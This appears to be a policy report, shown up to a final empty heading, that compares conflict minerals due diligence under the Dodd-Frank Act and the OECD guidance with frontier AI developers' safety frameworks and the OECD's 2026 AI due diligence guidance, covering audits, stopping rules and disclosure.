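# Lessons from conflict minerals due diligence for frontier AI risk management frameworks

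## Conflict minerals rules and AI safety frameworks: the background

Conflict minerals are tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold when their trade may finance armed groups. The four metals are abbreviated as 3TG, or 3T without gold. The term is used mainly in connection with the wars in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In July 2010 the United States Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation. Section 1502 of the act led to a rule requiring companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look into where these metals come from and publish what they find. Industry bodies and the European Union set up their own schemes. The rule and these schemes share the idea that a company should find out what harm its business is tied to, act on it, and tell the public.

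Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now assess their own risks, much as companies do under the conflict minerals rules. They write safety frameworks that name the dangers their models could pose and promise tests and safeguards. These frameworks are only a few years old, whereas the minerals rules date from 2010 and economists have measured what happened in Congo afterwards. If the two cases are similar enough, the minerals record can help show what self-assessment by companies can achieve.

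### War and mining in eastern Congo

In 1996 Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion against Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), and Mobutu fell the next year. From 1998 to 2003 Congo and eight other African countries fought a second war. It killed at least 3 million people, according to *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last in a long series of reviews of the US minerals rule by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The peace of 2003 did not hold in the east. Monitors counted about 120 armed groups there in 2020, some with 30 or 40 fighters and some with more than a thousand. By the end of 2023 conflict had displaced an estimated 6.7 million people inside the country.

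M23, which re-emerged in November 2021 and has the support of Rwanda's army, is currently the group that matters most for the minerals trade. According to a press release by the campaign group Global Witness, which allAfrica (2026) carried in September, M23 has occupied the mines at Rubaya, in North Kivu province, since April 2024. The mines yield around 15% of the world's coltan, the ore of tantalum, according to the same release.

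Armed groups rarely need to dig for minerals themselves, because they can charge miners a daily fee to enter the pit, or for "security", and take monthly payments from traders and pit managers. UN investigators estimated that such fees bring in $15,000 to $20,000 a month or more in North Kivu, assuming at least 100 diggers per mine. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) describes how armed men also trade in minerals, force miners to work for them, loot, and monopolise the sale of beer, cigarettes or palm oil at the mines. It includes units of the Congolese army among these armed men. Global Witness puts M23's earnings from Rubaya much higher, at $800,000 a month, as reported in *Rwanda Launders Congo's Conflict Coltan Into Global Tech, Probe Finds* (Ncube, 2026). In September 2026 Amnesty International accused M23 of unlawfully killing miners while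 trafficking minerals to Rwanda, according to *Amnesty accuses M23 of abuses amounting to war crimes at Congo mines* (ABC News, 2026).

Still, minerals did not start these wars. The experts GAO interviewed said mineral money sustains the fighting, and named land disputes, ethnic tension, weak government and the aims of neighbouring states as causes. Stoop and colleagues cite an estimate that only 8% of the conflicts are over natural resources. Armed groups also have other income. M23 taxes households and crops, and UN investigators found that it took about $27,000 a month from people carrying goods across a single border post. Even a minerals rule that worked perfectly would therefore leave much of the violence in place, and a fair assessment of the rules should take this into account.

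### From the pit to the phone

Suppose a digger fills a bag with coltan at an artisanal mine, where people work by hand with hardly any machinery. If the mine belongs to a traceability scheme, someone tags the bag there, and the tag is supposed to stay with it until export. The digger sells the ore to a trader, who takes it to an exporter. The exporter may combine it with ore from other pits before shipping it abroad to a smelter, which turns it into tantalum. A component maker buys the tantalum and builds capacitors, which store energy in electronic circuits. The capacitors go onto circuit boards, and the boards go into phones sold under a brand's name.

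Brands can see very little of this chain. Industry sources told GAO that a company may have about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers, and some electronic parts pass back and forth between two or three factories before moving on. Most brands therefore try to identify smelters by sending a questionnaire to their direct suppliers, who send it to their own suppliers, and so on.

It makes sense to stop at the smelter because the supply chain is wide at both ends and narrow in the middle. A Congolese official estimated that the country has 4,000 to 5,000 3TG mines, and far more factories use the metals, but all the ore has to pass through a limited set of smelters and refiners (both called "smelters" from here on). Nobody had a decent list of these plants before the US rule. Company disclosures raised the known number from about 180 to more than a thousand, according to the EU Tax Observatory's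 *Supply Chain Due Diligence Impacts and Avoidance through Legal Havens* (2025). Inspecting a thousand plants is a lot of work but feasible.

Tin, tantalum and tungsten ores come out of the ground with other rock, which can help identify where the ore was mined. The smelter removes that rock, and afterwards nobody can test the metal for its origin. A brand that wants to know about the mine therefore has to rely on what the smelter knew.

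Smelters respond to pressure. By March 2011, two coalitions of electronics companies, whose members included Apple, HP, Microsoft and Nokia, had announced that they would buy only from smelters that could show their minerals did not fund the conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying there.

The checkpoint's weakness is that smelters mostly inspect paperwork. If someone upstream has tagged a bag falsely, an honest smelter will pass the false claim on. UN investigators have reported smugglers doing this with documents from traceability schemes. In an investigation that allAfrica (2026) republished in June, Global Witness says that more than 2,000 tonnes of coltan smuggled from Rubaya have entered world markets. Smelter checks suit gold least, because it is easy to hide and melt, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets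 in the Middle East and Asia that the US rule does not reach.

### Due diligence and safety frameworks

The standard definition of due diligence in this setting comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011. Under Principle 17, a company carries out due diligence to "identify, prevent, mitigate and account for" the harm it does to people's rights. The company assesses actual and possible harm, acts on what it finds, tracks its response, and tells others how it is addressing the harm. It has to keep doing this because the risks change as the business and its surroundings change. Due diligence concerns risks to the people affected, so the Principles treat it as insufficient for a company to consider only risks to its own reputation or profits, as in ordinary risk management.

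How much a company must do depends on its part in the harm. Principles 13 and 19 separate three situations:

- A company that causes harm should stop or prevent it.
- A company that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use its leverage over the others involved to reduce what remains.
- A company may have done neither, and be connected to the harm only because a supplier or other business partner caused it. Here the right response depends on how much leverage the company has, how much it needs the partner, how severe the abuse is, and whether walking away would itself hurt people.

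A phone brand with Congolese tantalum in its capacitors will usually say that it is at the end of the supply chain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has turned the general idea of due diligence into five steps for minerals companies. Nearly all companies that carry out due diligence under the US conflict minerals rule use these steps.

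A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's written policy on dangerous abilities in its own models. The developer chooses which abilities to test for, typically the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model or limits on who may use it. In the basic arrangement, the same company that writes the policy also tests new models against the thresholds and decides whether it has passed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers pledged to publish such policies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists examples from Google DeepMind, Amazon, the South Korean company NAVER and the Emirati company G42. Outside researchers have begun to evaluate the documents, for instance in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety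 Frameworks* (2025).

### Paper, conduct and harm

People who argue about whether a regime like this "worked" often mean different things. Some mean that companies filed the reports or published the policies the rule required (paper). Others mean that companies behaved differently as a result, for example by dropping a supplier or holding back a product (conduct). Others mean that fewer people got hurt (harm). Each case in the later sections gets a verdict on all three levels where the evidence allows one.

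The US minerals rule shows how far apart the levels can be. In 2023, 1,017 companies filed disclosures. From a random sample of 100, GAO estimated that 97% of filers had made the basic inquiry into their minerals' country of origin, which is close to complete success on paper.

The results for company conduct are mixed. About 63% of filers reached a preliminary view of where their minerals came from, 14 percentage points more than in 2015, and one company reported removing every smelter that did not meet an audit standard. However, about 62% of the companies that went on to full due diligence could not say whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. Only 15% could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not. This unanimity is somewhat suspicious, because a company with bad news has good reason to remain unsure.

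GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and it found that violence had spread around informal gold mines. The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the result. Experts told GAO that they would never have expected a disclosure rule alone to reduce the violence much. That is a fair defence of the rule, but it also means that a thousand filings a year were never good evidence of what was happening at the mines. *Getting Critical Minerals Certification and Due Diligence Right In the DRC-Rwanda Accord*, a Just Security article by a practitioner with more than 15 years in the field, is more critical, arguing that due diligence has often turned into "paper processes" that let companies pass an audit while nobody examines why they made a particular purchase.

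Evidence that companies changed their conduct does not show that anyone was better off. Many companies responded to Section 1502 by refusing to buy from the region at all, which kept their supply chains clean but took away miners' income.

For AI, the harm level will be the hardest to judge. Violence in Congo is frequent, so researchers can count events before and after a rule. The worst outcomes that AI safety frameworks address are supposed to be rare or never happen, so a few years without a catastrophe would look much the same under a good framework, a useless one or none. Most of the evidence will therefore be about paper and conduct, and the minerals case is a reason not to treat good paperwork as proof of good conduct.

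### Why compare them, and where the comparison strains

Conflict minerals rules and AI safety frameworks both rely on companies to assess themselves. The SEC rule requires a company's inquiry into the origin of its minerals to be reasonable and in good faith but does not prescribe how to conduct it, and an AI developer has similar freedom in choosing its tests and thresholds.

Outsiders see little in either case. Smelters treat their sources as commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes give brands only a combined list of source countries for all the smelters in the programme. An AI developer's unreleased models and internal test results are at least as hard to see. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the idea of an "accountability horizon", from Cobbe and colleagues (2023), to describe how AI firms themselves also see little beyond the partners they have contracts with.

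In both fields, the harm falls on people outside the transaction. A family near a mine in North Kivu has no contract with a phone brand, and the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model behind it. Neither can protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere, so market pressure on the companies is weak. Global Witness also warns that demand from AI and data centres could itself worsen the harm from conflict coltan.

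The comparison calls for caution, though, because a phone brand checking its suppliers has to find out what strangers did at a mine several transactions away, whereas an AI developer can test its own model whenever it likes. Smuggling and false tags, which cause much of the trouble in Congo, therefore have no close equivalent in these tests, and they are not a reason to predict that safety frameworks will fail.

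A brand that discovers a bad smelter can look for another one, even if switching is slow and expensive. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model may have to delay or restrict the product its business depends on, so it has a stronger motive not to look hard for one. The developer also has a weaker excuse under the UN Guiding Principles, because if its own model does damage, it looks much more like a company that causes or contributes to harm than one connected to harm only through a supplier. Misuse by a customer is less clear, and could count as contribution or as mere connection depending on what the developer knew and did.

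### Earlier writing on the link

Several authors have applied parts of this thinking to AI. The closest early example is *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), which deals with catastrophic risks and bases its human rights advice heavily on the UN Guiding Principles. It recommends that organisations start human rights due diligence as early as possible in an AI system's life and repeat it regularly.

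Widder and Wong (2023), in *Thinking Upstream*, argue that AI ethics is partly a supply chain problem. They compare Nike, which at first denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories in the 1990s, with OpenAI, which responded to criticism over Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour partly by pointing to a subcontractor. They suggest compulsory disclosure, in which the SEC could have a role, but also cite critics who doubt that documentation can change how suppliers behave. They focus on labour and other upstream conditions and do not discuss dangerous capabilities. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* adds evidence on the industry's structure, which regulators would otherwise have to assume.

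*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) turns the Guiding Principles into tests of a model's outputs. It judges each risk by how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be repaired, and how likely it is. The paper applies these tests to five models writing political news and deliberately excludes the supply chain. The OECD has since extended its own due diligence approach to AI in guidance that Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* dates to 19 February 2026.

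None of these works compares the results of the conflict minerals rules with AI safety frameworks, and no other published study appears to do so. The inferences from one to the other in the following sections are therefore original to this report.

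## The OECD guidance, from minerals in 2011 to AI in 2026

The OECD (2011) consulted companies, campaign groups, the United Nations and eleven African governments, including Congo's, before publishing due diligence guidance for companies that buy minerals from war zones and other high-risk areas. It published due diligence guidance for AI in February 2026. Both are voluntary, but the minerals guidance is stricter because it names harms that no buyer should tolerate, sets a deadline for fixing lesser ones and requires an outside audit. The AI guidance applies to many more kinds of company and does more for people who have already suffered harm, but it lets each developer decide how much risk is too much.

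### Five steps for mineral companies

The OECD divides due diligence at the smelter. "Upstream" companies, from the mine up to and including the smelter, have to find out about the mine, while "downstream" companies, from metal traders to phone brands, have to find out about the smelter. Gold got its own supplement in 2012. For tin, tantalum and tungsten, the OECD assigns the work as follows.

1. Management systems. Every company adopts a policy on minerals from conflict areas, puts senior staff in charge of it and writes it into supplier contracts. Local exporters record the mine of origin, the transport route and all payments to officials, soldiers or armed groups. Smelters obtain these records through their contracts with traders and keep them for at least five years. Brands set up a system to identify the smelters in their supply chain and the countries each smelter's minerals came from.
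2. Risk assessment. Upstream companies look for red flags, such as ore declared as coming from a country with hardly any known reserves of it. They set up teams, often jointly, to examine conditions on the ground. Brands identify their smelters as best they can and judge whether those smelters have done their own checks properly.
3. Response. Staff report the risks to senior management. The company then keeps trading while the supplier fixes the problem, suspends trade during the fix, or ends the relationship. Upstream companies also publish their plan and give local people time to respond to it. Brands put pressure on suppliers and help to train them.
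4. Third-party audit. An independent auditor examines the smelter's due diligence. The auditor must have no financial ties to the smelter and must not have provided it with other services in the previous 24 months.
5. Public reporting. Companies report on their due diligence every year, if they like as part of an existing annual or sustainability report.

The audit takes place at the smelter because the supply chain is narrowest there, and one audit can serve every brand that uses the plant. A brand may rely on an industry scheme to organise the checks, but it remains responsible for its own due diligence.

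The auditor checks the smelter's procedures, including its controls, risk assessments and the information it passes on, against the guidance. A good result therefore means that the smelter looked for armed groups competently, but it is weaker evidence that there were none. This difference matters at the Rubaya mines, which a later section covers.

### When a buyer has to stop

Annex II of the minerals guidance is a model policy that companies can adopt. It specifies in advance which risks a buyer may try to reduce while continuing to trade with a supplier, and which should lead it to suspend or end trade.

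A company has to suspend or end trade with a supplier immediately if it finds a reasonable risk that the supplier is linked to anyone who commits serious abuses or supports non-state armed groups. Serious abuses are torture, forced labour, the worst forms of child labour, war crimes, and other gross violations such as widespread sexual violence. Support includes buying minerals from a group that controls a mine or paying its illegal taxes. "Reasonable risk" is a fairly low standard, since the company does not need proof that a given purchase of ore paid for weapons.

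A smelter that buys coltan from an exporter in North Kivu might learn from its assessment team that some of the ore probably comes from Rubaya, where M23 controls the mines and takes money from the trade. Because M23 is a non-state armed group, the OECD's model policy requires the smelter to stop buying from the exporter at once, even if the exporter offers to clean up its sourcing over the next few months. The OECD wrote the policy for every company in the chain, so if the smelter ignores the report, a brand that learns of the link has the same duty towards the smelter.

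Now suppose the armed men at the pit are Congolese soldiers who illegally charge each digger to enter. The smelter may keep buying, provided it immediately adopts a plan with its suppliers to end the practice. The OECD suggests measures such as alerting the mines ministry, getting traders to disclose what they pay the soldiers, and setting up a trust fund to pay for security openly. The plan also needs an indicator, such as the percentage of minerals that soldiers illegally tax. If the smelter sees no significant measurable improvement within six months of adopting the plan, it should stop buying from the supplier for at least three months. It can set targets for the supplier to meet before trade resumes.

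The six-month limit also applies to bribery, false declarations of origin, money laundering and unpaid taxes.

The response depends on whether soldiers or M23 rob the miner, even though the miner loses the same money either way. This is probably because soldiers have a lawful job at a mine, which the OECD describes as "solely to maintain the rule of law", and a buyer can press for them to return to it. M23 has no such job, and a plan to make its taxes fairer would amount to a business relationship with it. If soldiers torture miners or force them to work, however, the buyer has to end the trade immediately.

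### Why the OECD prefers buyers to stay

Outside the cases that call for an immediate stop, the OECD prefers that a company stay and push for improvement, partly because mining supports many poor people. The OECD's *Due diligence essentials for responsible minerals* cites an estimate that artisanal and small-scale mining is a key livelihood for at least 45 million people, and puts the share of tantalum from such mining at 25%. When a careful buyer leaves, these people lose income or sell to a less careful buyer.

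A company that stops buying from an exporter also loses most of its influence over it. The OECD therefore recommends long-term relationships with suppliers over one-off contracts, where practicable, so that a buyer has some leverage when a problem comes up.

Companies could use "we are engaging with our supplier" as an excuse for years. The six-month limit addresses this reasonably well, even though a supplier can come back after three months with a new plan.

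Annex II also creates the opposite risk, which is harder to fix. Brands often cannot tell where their metal came from, and a reasonable risk of a link to an armed group is enough to require them to stop buying immediately. A cautious company lawyer could easily decide it is safest to buy nothing from the region. The OECD wanted the guidance to encourage "sustainable corporate engagement" in mining, so this reaction, though understandable, would defeat much of its purpose.

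### How far industry followed the minerals guidance

Companies mostly meet the guidance through industry schemes, so it matters whether the schemes require the right things and whether members do them. According to a progress report to the OECD's governing council (OECD, 2022), industry organisations representing about 90% of gold refining, 95% of tantalum production and 85% of tin production had set due diligence requirements for their members. The OECD's staff had assessed how closely each organisation matched the guidance.

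These percentages are high, but they measure only coverage. An organisation can represent nearly all the world's tantalum production while some of its members do their checks badly.

The evidence on practice is less favorable. The OECD also studied company disclosures and found that the share showing at least some increase in due diligence effort rose from 31% in 2014 to 53% in 2018. Among smelters and refiners of the four metals, it rose from 9% to 31%. Despite this big improvement, more than two-thirds of smelters and refiners still showed no visible progress seven years after the guidance came out. These figures are shares of companies, while the coverage figures are shares of production, so a few large, diligent plants could explain part of the gap. Some smelters may also do more than they publish, but a scheme's rules are still a poor guide to what its members do.

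Governments also varied in how much they promoted the guidance. All 47 that signed up to the recommendation had promised to promote it, but 36% of them did not answer the OECD's questionnaire or did not discuss the minerals guidance in their answers. Many did little more than post a link on a website.

The guidance spread well beyond the governments that signed up to it. China, the United Arab Emirates, Congo and Rwanda, among others, refer to it in official policies, and the London Metal Exchange based requirements on it for all the metal brands it lists. The OECD thinks compulsory laws in the United States and the European Union probably helped drive this voluntary progress. If so, the minerals record is little evidence of what voluntary guidance achieves without a law behind it.

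### The 2026 guidance for AI

Two OECD committees approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026, and the OECD released it the next month at the India AI Impact Summit. Its six steps are to:

1. build responsible conduct into policies and management
2. identify and assess harms
3. stop, prevent or reduce them
4. track the results
5. communicate what the company has done
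6. provide or cooperate in remedy.

The opening steps closely resemble those for minerals. Tracking takes the place of the audit, and remedy is an addition.

The OECD's AI guidance addresses three overlapping groups of companies. Suppliers of inputs provide data, code, money, computing power or chips. Developers and operators design, build, test, release or run AI systems. Users are companies in any sector, such as banks and manufacturers, that use AI in their work. The guidance excludes the mining of raw materials for AI hardware, which separate guidance covers, so the minerals guidance still applies to tantalum used in data centres.

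Most of the detailed advice is for developers and operators. A model developer that followed the OECD's suggestions would make its board responsible for AI risk, set thresholds for the risk it accepts, and give staff a way to raise complaints. Before releasing a system, it would check for dangers such as theft of the model and misuse by its own staff. It would have experts attack the model to find weaknesses, protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), release the model in stages, and restrict risky uses. If it doubted that it could train a safe model at the planned size, it could try a smaller one first. It would publish the significant risks it found, details of its tests, and information on attempts to bypass its safeguards. Much of this resembles what the largest developers already promise in their safety frameworks.

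The guidance also helps clarify when a developer shares responsibility for what a customer does, which the UN Guiding Principles leave open. In one hypothetical OECD example, a company sells software for monitoring workers' emails and behaviour, and a customer with a reported fine for union-busting uses it to identify and dismiss workers who are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm, because the product's intended use was likely to cause it, the safeguards were inadequate and the customer's record was a warning. If a university obtains the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because it had no good reason to expect this.

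This test is sensible, and demanding for general-purpose models. Developers know that some people will try to use such models for cyberattacks or weapons, so they could rarely claim that such misuse was unforeseeable. Whether they contributed to the harm would then depend mainly on their safeguards.

The OECD's example for suppliers is a company that buys labelled medical images from a firm whose workers suffer psychologically from viewing them. At first, the buyer is only linked to the harm, and should use its influence to improve conditions. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may be contributing to the harm.

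In its AI guidance, the OECD asks companies to involve affected people throughout, including before major decisions. It wants this engagement to be "two-way, conducted in good faith and responsive", but accepts that a very large company may be unable to consult people about each of hundreds of systems. The minerals guidance has similar but narrower duties, mainly to consult people about plans for reducing risks.

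The AI guidance improves most on the minerals guidance in its treatment of remedy. A company that causes or contributes to harm should try to put the victims back where they would have been without it. The OECD lists compensation, medical care, apologies and shutting down the system among the options. The minerals guidance has a complaints mechanism to warn companies about risks, but none of its five steps is about repairing the damage, such as compensating a digger who has lost a month's earnings to an armed group.

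### What the AI text leaves out

The AI guidance has no equivalent of Annex II in the minerals guidance. The OECD describes its approach as "risk-agnostic" so that the text can "remain evergreen", and expects each company to identify its own priorities. A box of potentially high-risk uses, which the OECD took from other frameworks, includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but a use's inclusion does not commit anyone to stopping at a given point. Developers set their own risk thresholds, whereas the minerals guidance does not let smelters decide how much forced labour to tolerate.

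The closest thing to a stopping rule in the AI guidance is a suggestion that, when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, it is "important to cease development and deployment" until the company can manage the risk. This goes further than the minerals guidance in one respect, because the company would be stopping work on its own product. But the suggestion appears among "practical examples for implementation", and the OECD notes that not every example will suit every situation. It also applies later than Annex II, which requires action on a reasonable risk. For an AI model that could help to build a weapon, waiting until harm is imminent may be too late.

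The 2026 AI guidance also drops the six-month deadline in the 2011 minerals guidance. Companies should instead agree "reasonable and clearly defined timelines" with their business partners, which could mean six weeks or three years.

Audits are optional in the AI guidance, whereas the minerals guidance devotes a whole step to them, with a defined scope and rules on the auditor's independence. The AI guidance lists "periodic internal or third-party reviews or audits" as one way for a company to track its own commitments, so an internal review would be enough. The glossary likewise states that tracking "can come in the form of independent, third-party audits". The OECD built the AI guidance on its 2018 general guidance for all industries, not on the minerals text, so it did not remove an audit requirement. But it had the stronger minerals model available and chose not to use it.

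This is strange because the OECD recognises that AI has something like smelters. It uses the term "control points" for a small number of companies that deal with many others, and suggests that chipmakers, very large online platforms and the companies behind foundation models (large models on which others build products) may qualify. It says that checking whether a control point does its own due diligence should give its business partners "some comfort". But while the OECD asked for smelters to be audited, it assumes that control points in AI are usually already subject to audits, public reporting or some form of regulation. The later section on independent audits covers whether anyone audits AI developers.

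An audit would arguably be more useful in AI than in minerals. A brand can usually replace a smelter, but the OECD notes that some AI developers and chipmakers are "difficult or impossible to disengage from" because there are so few. When a customer cannot leave, the OECD recommends that it record the problem internally, monitor it and reconsider if circumstances change. These steps put little pressure on the developer, and an outside audit would add some that the customer cannot.

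An auditor needs a standard to check against. The minerals guidance has fixed steps and a list of intolerable harms. An auditor applying the AI guidance would have to work from dozens of optional examples and thresholds that the developer wrote. Adding an audit requirement without firmer rules would probably achieve little.

The AI guidance also gives companies more room for commercial secrecy. The minerals guidance defines confidential matters as prices and supplier relationships, though it allows this definition to evolve. For AI, the OECD does not expect companies to disclose anything that may endanger their competitive position, unless investors need it. This exemption could well cover test results that make a new model look dangerous, and most of the people the model might harm are not investors.

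### Criticism and the case for flexibility

OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, spent two years pressing for stronger text. It was disappointed that the guidance "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI" and does not confront the use of AI by repressive governments. But it values the guidance's six steps, coverage of suppliers and users, and emphasis on affected people. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) was harsher. Its *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, published on the day of the release, called the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information".

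Some of this criticism is unfair to the text. TUAC complains that the guidance does not acknowledge the use of AI against unions, but the OECD's monitoring software example is about that use. TUAC also sees no mention of a role for stakeholders in actively monitoring risks. The guidance does propose a plan that lets them "assess and monitor" the company's processes, though only as one of its practical examples. On repressive governments, the OECD tells companies to avoid the use of AI to repress peaceful protest and to consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights.

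The main complaint, however, is still that the guidance mentions many harms in passing and rarely specifies what a company should do about any one of them. A union or campaign group trying to show that a company has fallen short would struggle to find a clause that the company has clearly broken.

Abelson and Bijelic (2026) argue for flexibility in *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Companies already face a surge of AI rules and standards that define risk management differently across jurisdictions, and the understanding of AI risks keeps changing. The guidance therefore includes tables that match each of its steps to related provisions elsewhere. The table for the first step alone covers 18 laws, standards and frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. A company could use the tables to avoid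 duplicating work, although the OECD cautions that meeting one framework's provision does not automatically satisfy another's.

This is a good argument against a detailed list of technical risks, which would quickly become outdated, but it is less convincing against a short list of outcomes that no company should accept. Torture and forced labour were intolerable long before 2011, and substantial help with a weapon capable of mass killing will not become acceptable with the next generation of models. A better defence of the OECD is probably that it had to write one text for chipmakers, hospitals, banks and model developers, and get many governments to agree to it. The minerals guidance dealt with a much narrower trade, and with harms that UN investigators had already documented.

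### Uptake since February 2026

All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU officially support the guidance, according to Abelson and Bijelic. The OECD also planned an online tool with use cases and updates on new frameworks. Australia's contact point for the OECD said the tool would launch in mid-2026. OECD Watch hopes to get the most serious risks included in the use cases, which could supply some of the detail missing from the main text.

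Government support for the AI guidance does not show that developers have changed anything. Petterson, who reviewed the guidance in April and recommends it to any company, names no developer that has adopted it, and neither do OECD Watch or TUAC. Smelters moved slowly after 2011, so it would be unreasonable to expect much adoption in the first year. But American and European lawmakers soon helped the minerals guidance by using it in their own rules. The OECD warns companies not to rely on the AI guidance as "a blueprint for compliance" with the law.

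The guidance could also affect companies through complaints. Governments that follow the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies run national contact points, which consider alleged violations of those guidelines. The OECD expects the contact points to draw on the AI guidance in relevant cases, and OECD Watch is already advising civil society groups to cite it in complaints about harm from AI.

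## The US disclosure rule and what companies reported

The OECD guidance is voluntary. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act is mandatory, but it only requires companies to disclose information and does not ban any purchases. A phone maker could knowingly buy tantalum from a mine under M23's control and still comply with Section 1502, as long as its filing was honest. Congress expected that few companies would want to disclose such a purchase.

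The disclosure rule partly worked. Most filings do not answer the question Congress wanted answered, and a court and SEC staff have removed much of the pressure on companies to answer it. Companies and smelters changed their behaviour at a fairly modest cost, but it is hard to show that they did so because people read the filings.

### From product to report

The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012, and the first filings were due by the end of May 2014. The rule applies to companies that file annual reports with the SEC, including small and foreign companies.

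Suppose one of these companies sells cordless drills. The bits contain tungsten, and tin solder holds the circuit board together. Both metals are necessary for the drill to work, so the company has to file, even if it pays another firm to make the drills.

The company then asks which country the metals came from. The rule covers Congo and the nine countries that bordered it when the SEC wrote the rule, including Rwanda, Uganda and Angola. According to GAO, this inquiry is sufficient if the company obtains reasonably reliable statements that identify the smelters and show that the metal came from outside these countries or from scrap. The company can rely on a smelter's statements if a recognised industry group has designated the smelter "conflict-free". A company whose inquiry is sufficient describes it in a short document called Form SD and has nothing more to do that year.

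If the company has reason to believe that its tungsten may have come from the region and may not be scrap, it has to carry out due diligence under a recognised framework such as the OECD's. Unless the due diligence removes that suspicion, the company must also file a conflict minerals report. The report should describe the products concerned, the smelters, the country of origin, and the company's efforts to find the mine (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024, *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*).

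A company needs an independent audit only if it chooses to describe a product as "DRC conflict free" (DRC is the Democratic Republic of the Congo). The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company designed its due diligence in line with the framework and whether it did what its report describes. Like the OECD's smelter audits, this audit does not assess whether the tungsten financed an armed group.

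Under this arrangement, a company can avoid an audit by not using the favourable label, and none of the 100 companies in GAO's sample of 2023 filings used it. Among all 1,017 filers that year, seven submitted an audit, while 114 cited the SEC staff's guidance as their reason for not doing so. GAO recommended in 2016 that the Department of Commerce assess the accuracy of such audits and set standards for them, but the department had not done so by February 2023.

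### Why a filing might change anything

The SEC usually requires companies to disclose information to protect investors. Section 1502 uses disclosure to protect people in Central Africa. One of its congressional sponsors hoped the filings would help consumers and investors make better-informed decisions.

The theory is that disclosure will hurt a company whose metal may have funded a militia. Customers may buy less from it, investors may demand a higher return, and staff may be embarrassed to work there. To avoid this, the company presses its suppliers, who press the smelters, who turn away suspect ore. The militia then earns less from the mine and has less reason to fight for it. Baik and colleagues call the part about companies the "reputational cost hypothesis".

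They also give reasons why it might fail. A company with many tiers of suppliers may be unable to find out where its metal came from, and may report this and carry on. It may prefer the embarrassment to the expense of changing suppliers. The rule is not an embargo, so the company can legally keep buying the metal. The SEC can act against false or misleading filings but does not verify each one.

The theory also depends on people reading the filings. In a sample that Baik and colleagues analysed, people downloaded the average company's filing from the SEC's database 84 times a year, and half the filings had 53 downloads or fewer. Hardly any of these readers can have been shoppers. The theory can still hold, because a single campaigner or journalist can tell thousands of people what a filing contains, but it depends heavily on such intermediaries.

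Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, points out that supply chain disclosure laws were spreading even though few empirical studies had examined their effects and nobody had tested whether they put pressure on companies. Maciá uses the Section 1502 filings to study how consumers and investors respond. Their responses matter because companies have little to fear from publishing a bad filing if neither group reacts to it.

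### How the rule lost its force

As first written, the rule required companies to identify products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'" in their reports and on their websites. In April 2014, a few weeks before the first filings were due, a federal appeals court ruled on a challenge by the National Association of Manufacturers. It upheld most of the rule but held that forcing companies to make this statement violated their First Amendment right to free speech.

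Under the ruling, companies still had to investigate and report. Later that month, the SEC's staff told them they did not have to label their products "DRC conflict free", "not found to be DRC conflict free" or "DRC conflict undeterminable".

The label was probably a bigger loss than it might seem. A shopper can understand "not found to be conflict free" without knowing anything about tantalum, and a newspaper can print a list of the products labeled that way. Without the label, an outsider has to read several pages of prose, and perhaps a list of smelters, to work out whether one company did better than another.

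The case ended with a final judgment on 3 April 2017. Four days later, the SEC's staff went much further than the court, which had objected to one phrase. They announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that described only their country-of-origin inquiry and left out due diligence and the conflict minerals report, the most demanding part of the rule.

The due diligence requirement still formally exists. The 2017 statement does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who can take action against a company that ignores the requirement, and SEC staff described the statement to GAO as temporary. But in June 2024, the SEC's review of the rule was still on its long-term agenda, so the SEC was unlikely to act within a year. In *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), the law firm Skadden describes the rules as at "a practical standstill" and treats the statement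 as still in effect.

Most of the companies that still file have continued to do due diligence. GAO estimates that 94% of those that filed in 2023 did so. An industry source told GAO that companies keep reporting because of market pressure and fear of losing business. In 2017 the SEC asked whether it should keep the rule, and Baik and colleagues count 270 of the 323 comments as supporting it.

The 94% excludes companies that stopped filing. The number of filers fell every year from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose by 12 in 2023. Some people in the industry attribute the decline to the 2017 statement, saying that companies no longer expect a penalty. SEC officials point to mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes in what companies make. The timing supports the officials' explanation, because the decline began before the statement and does not seem to have sped up afterwards.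 Baik and colleagues, whose count differs slightly from GAO's, found 1,328 filers in 2014 and 1,223 in 2016.

### What the filings contain

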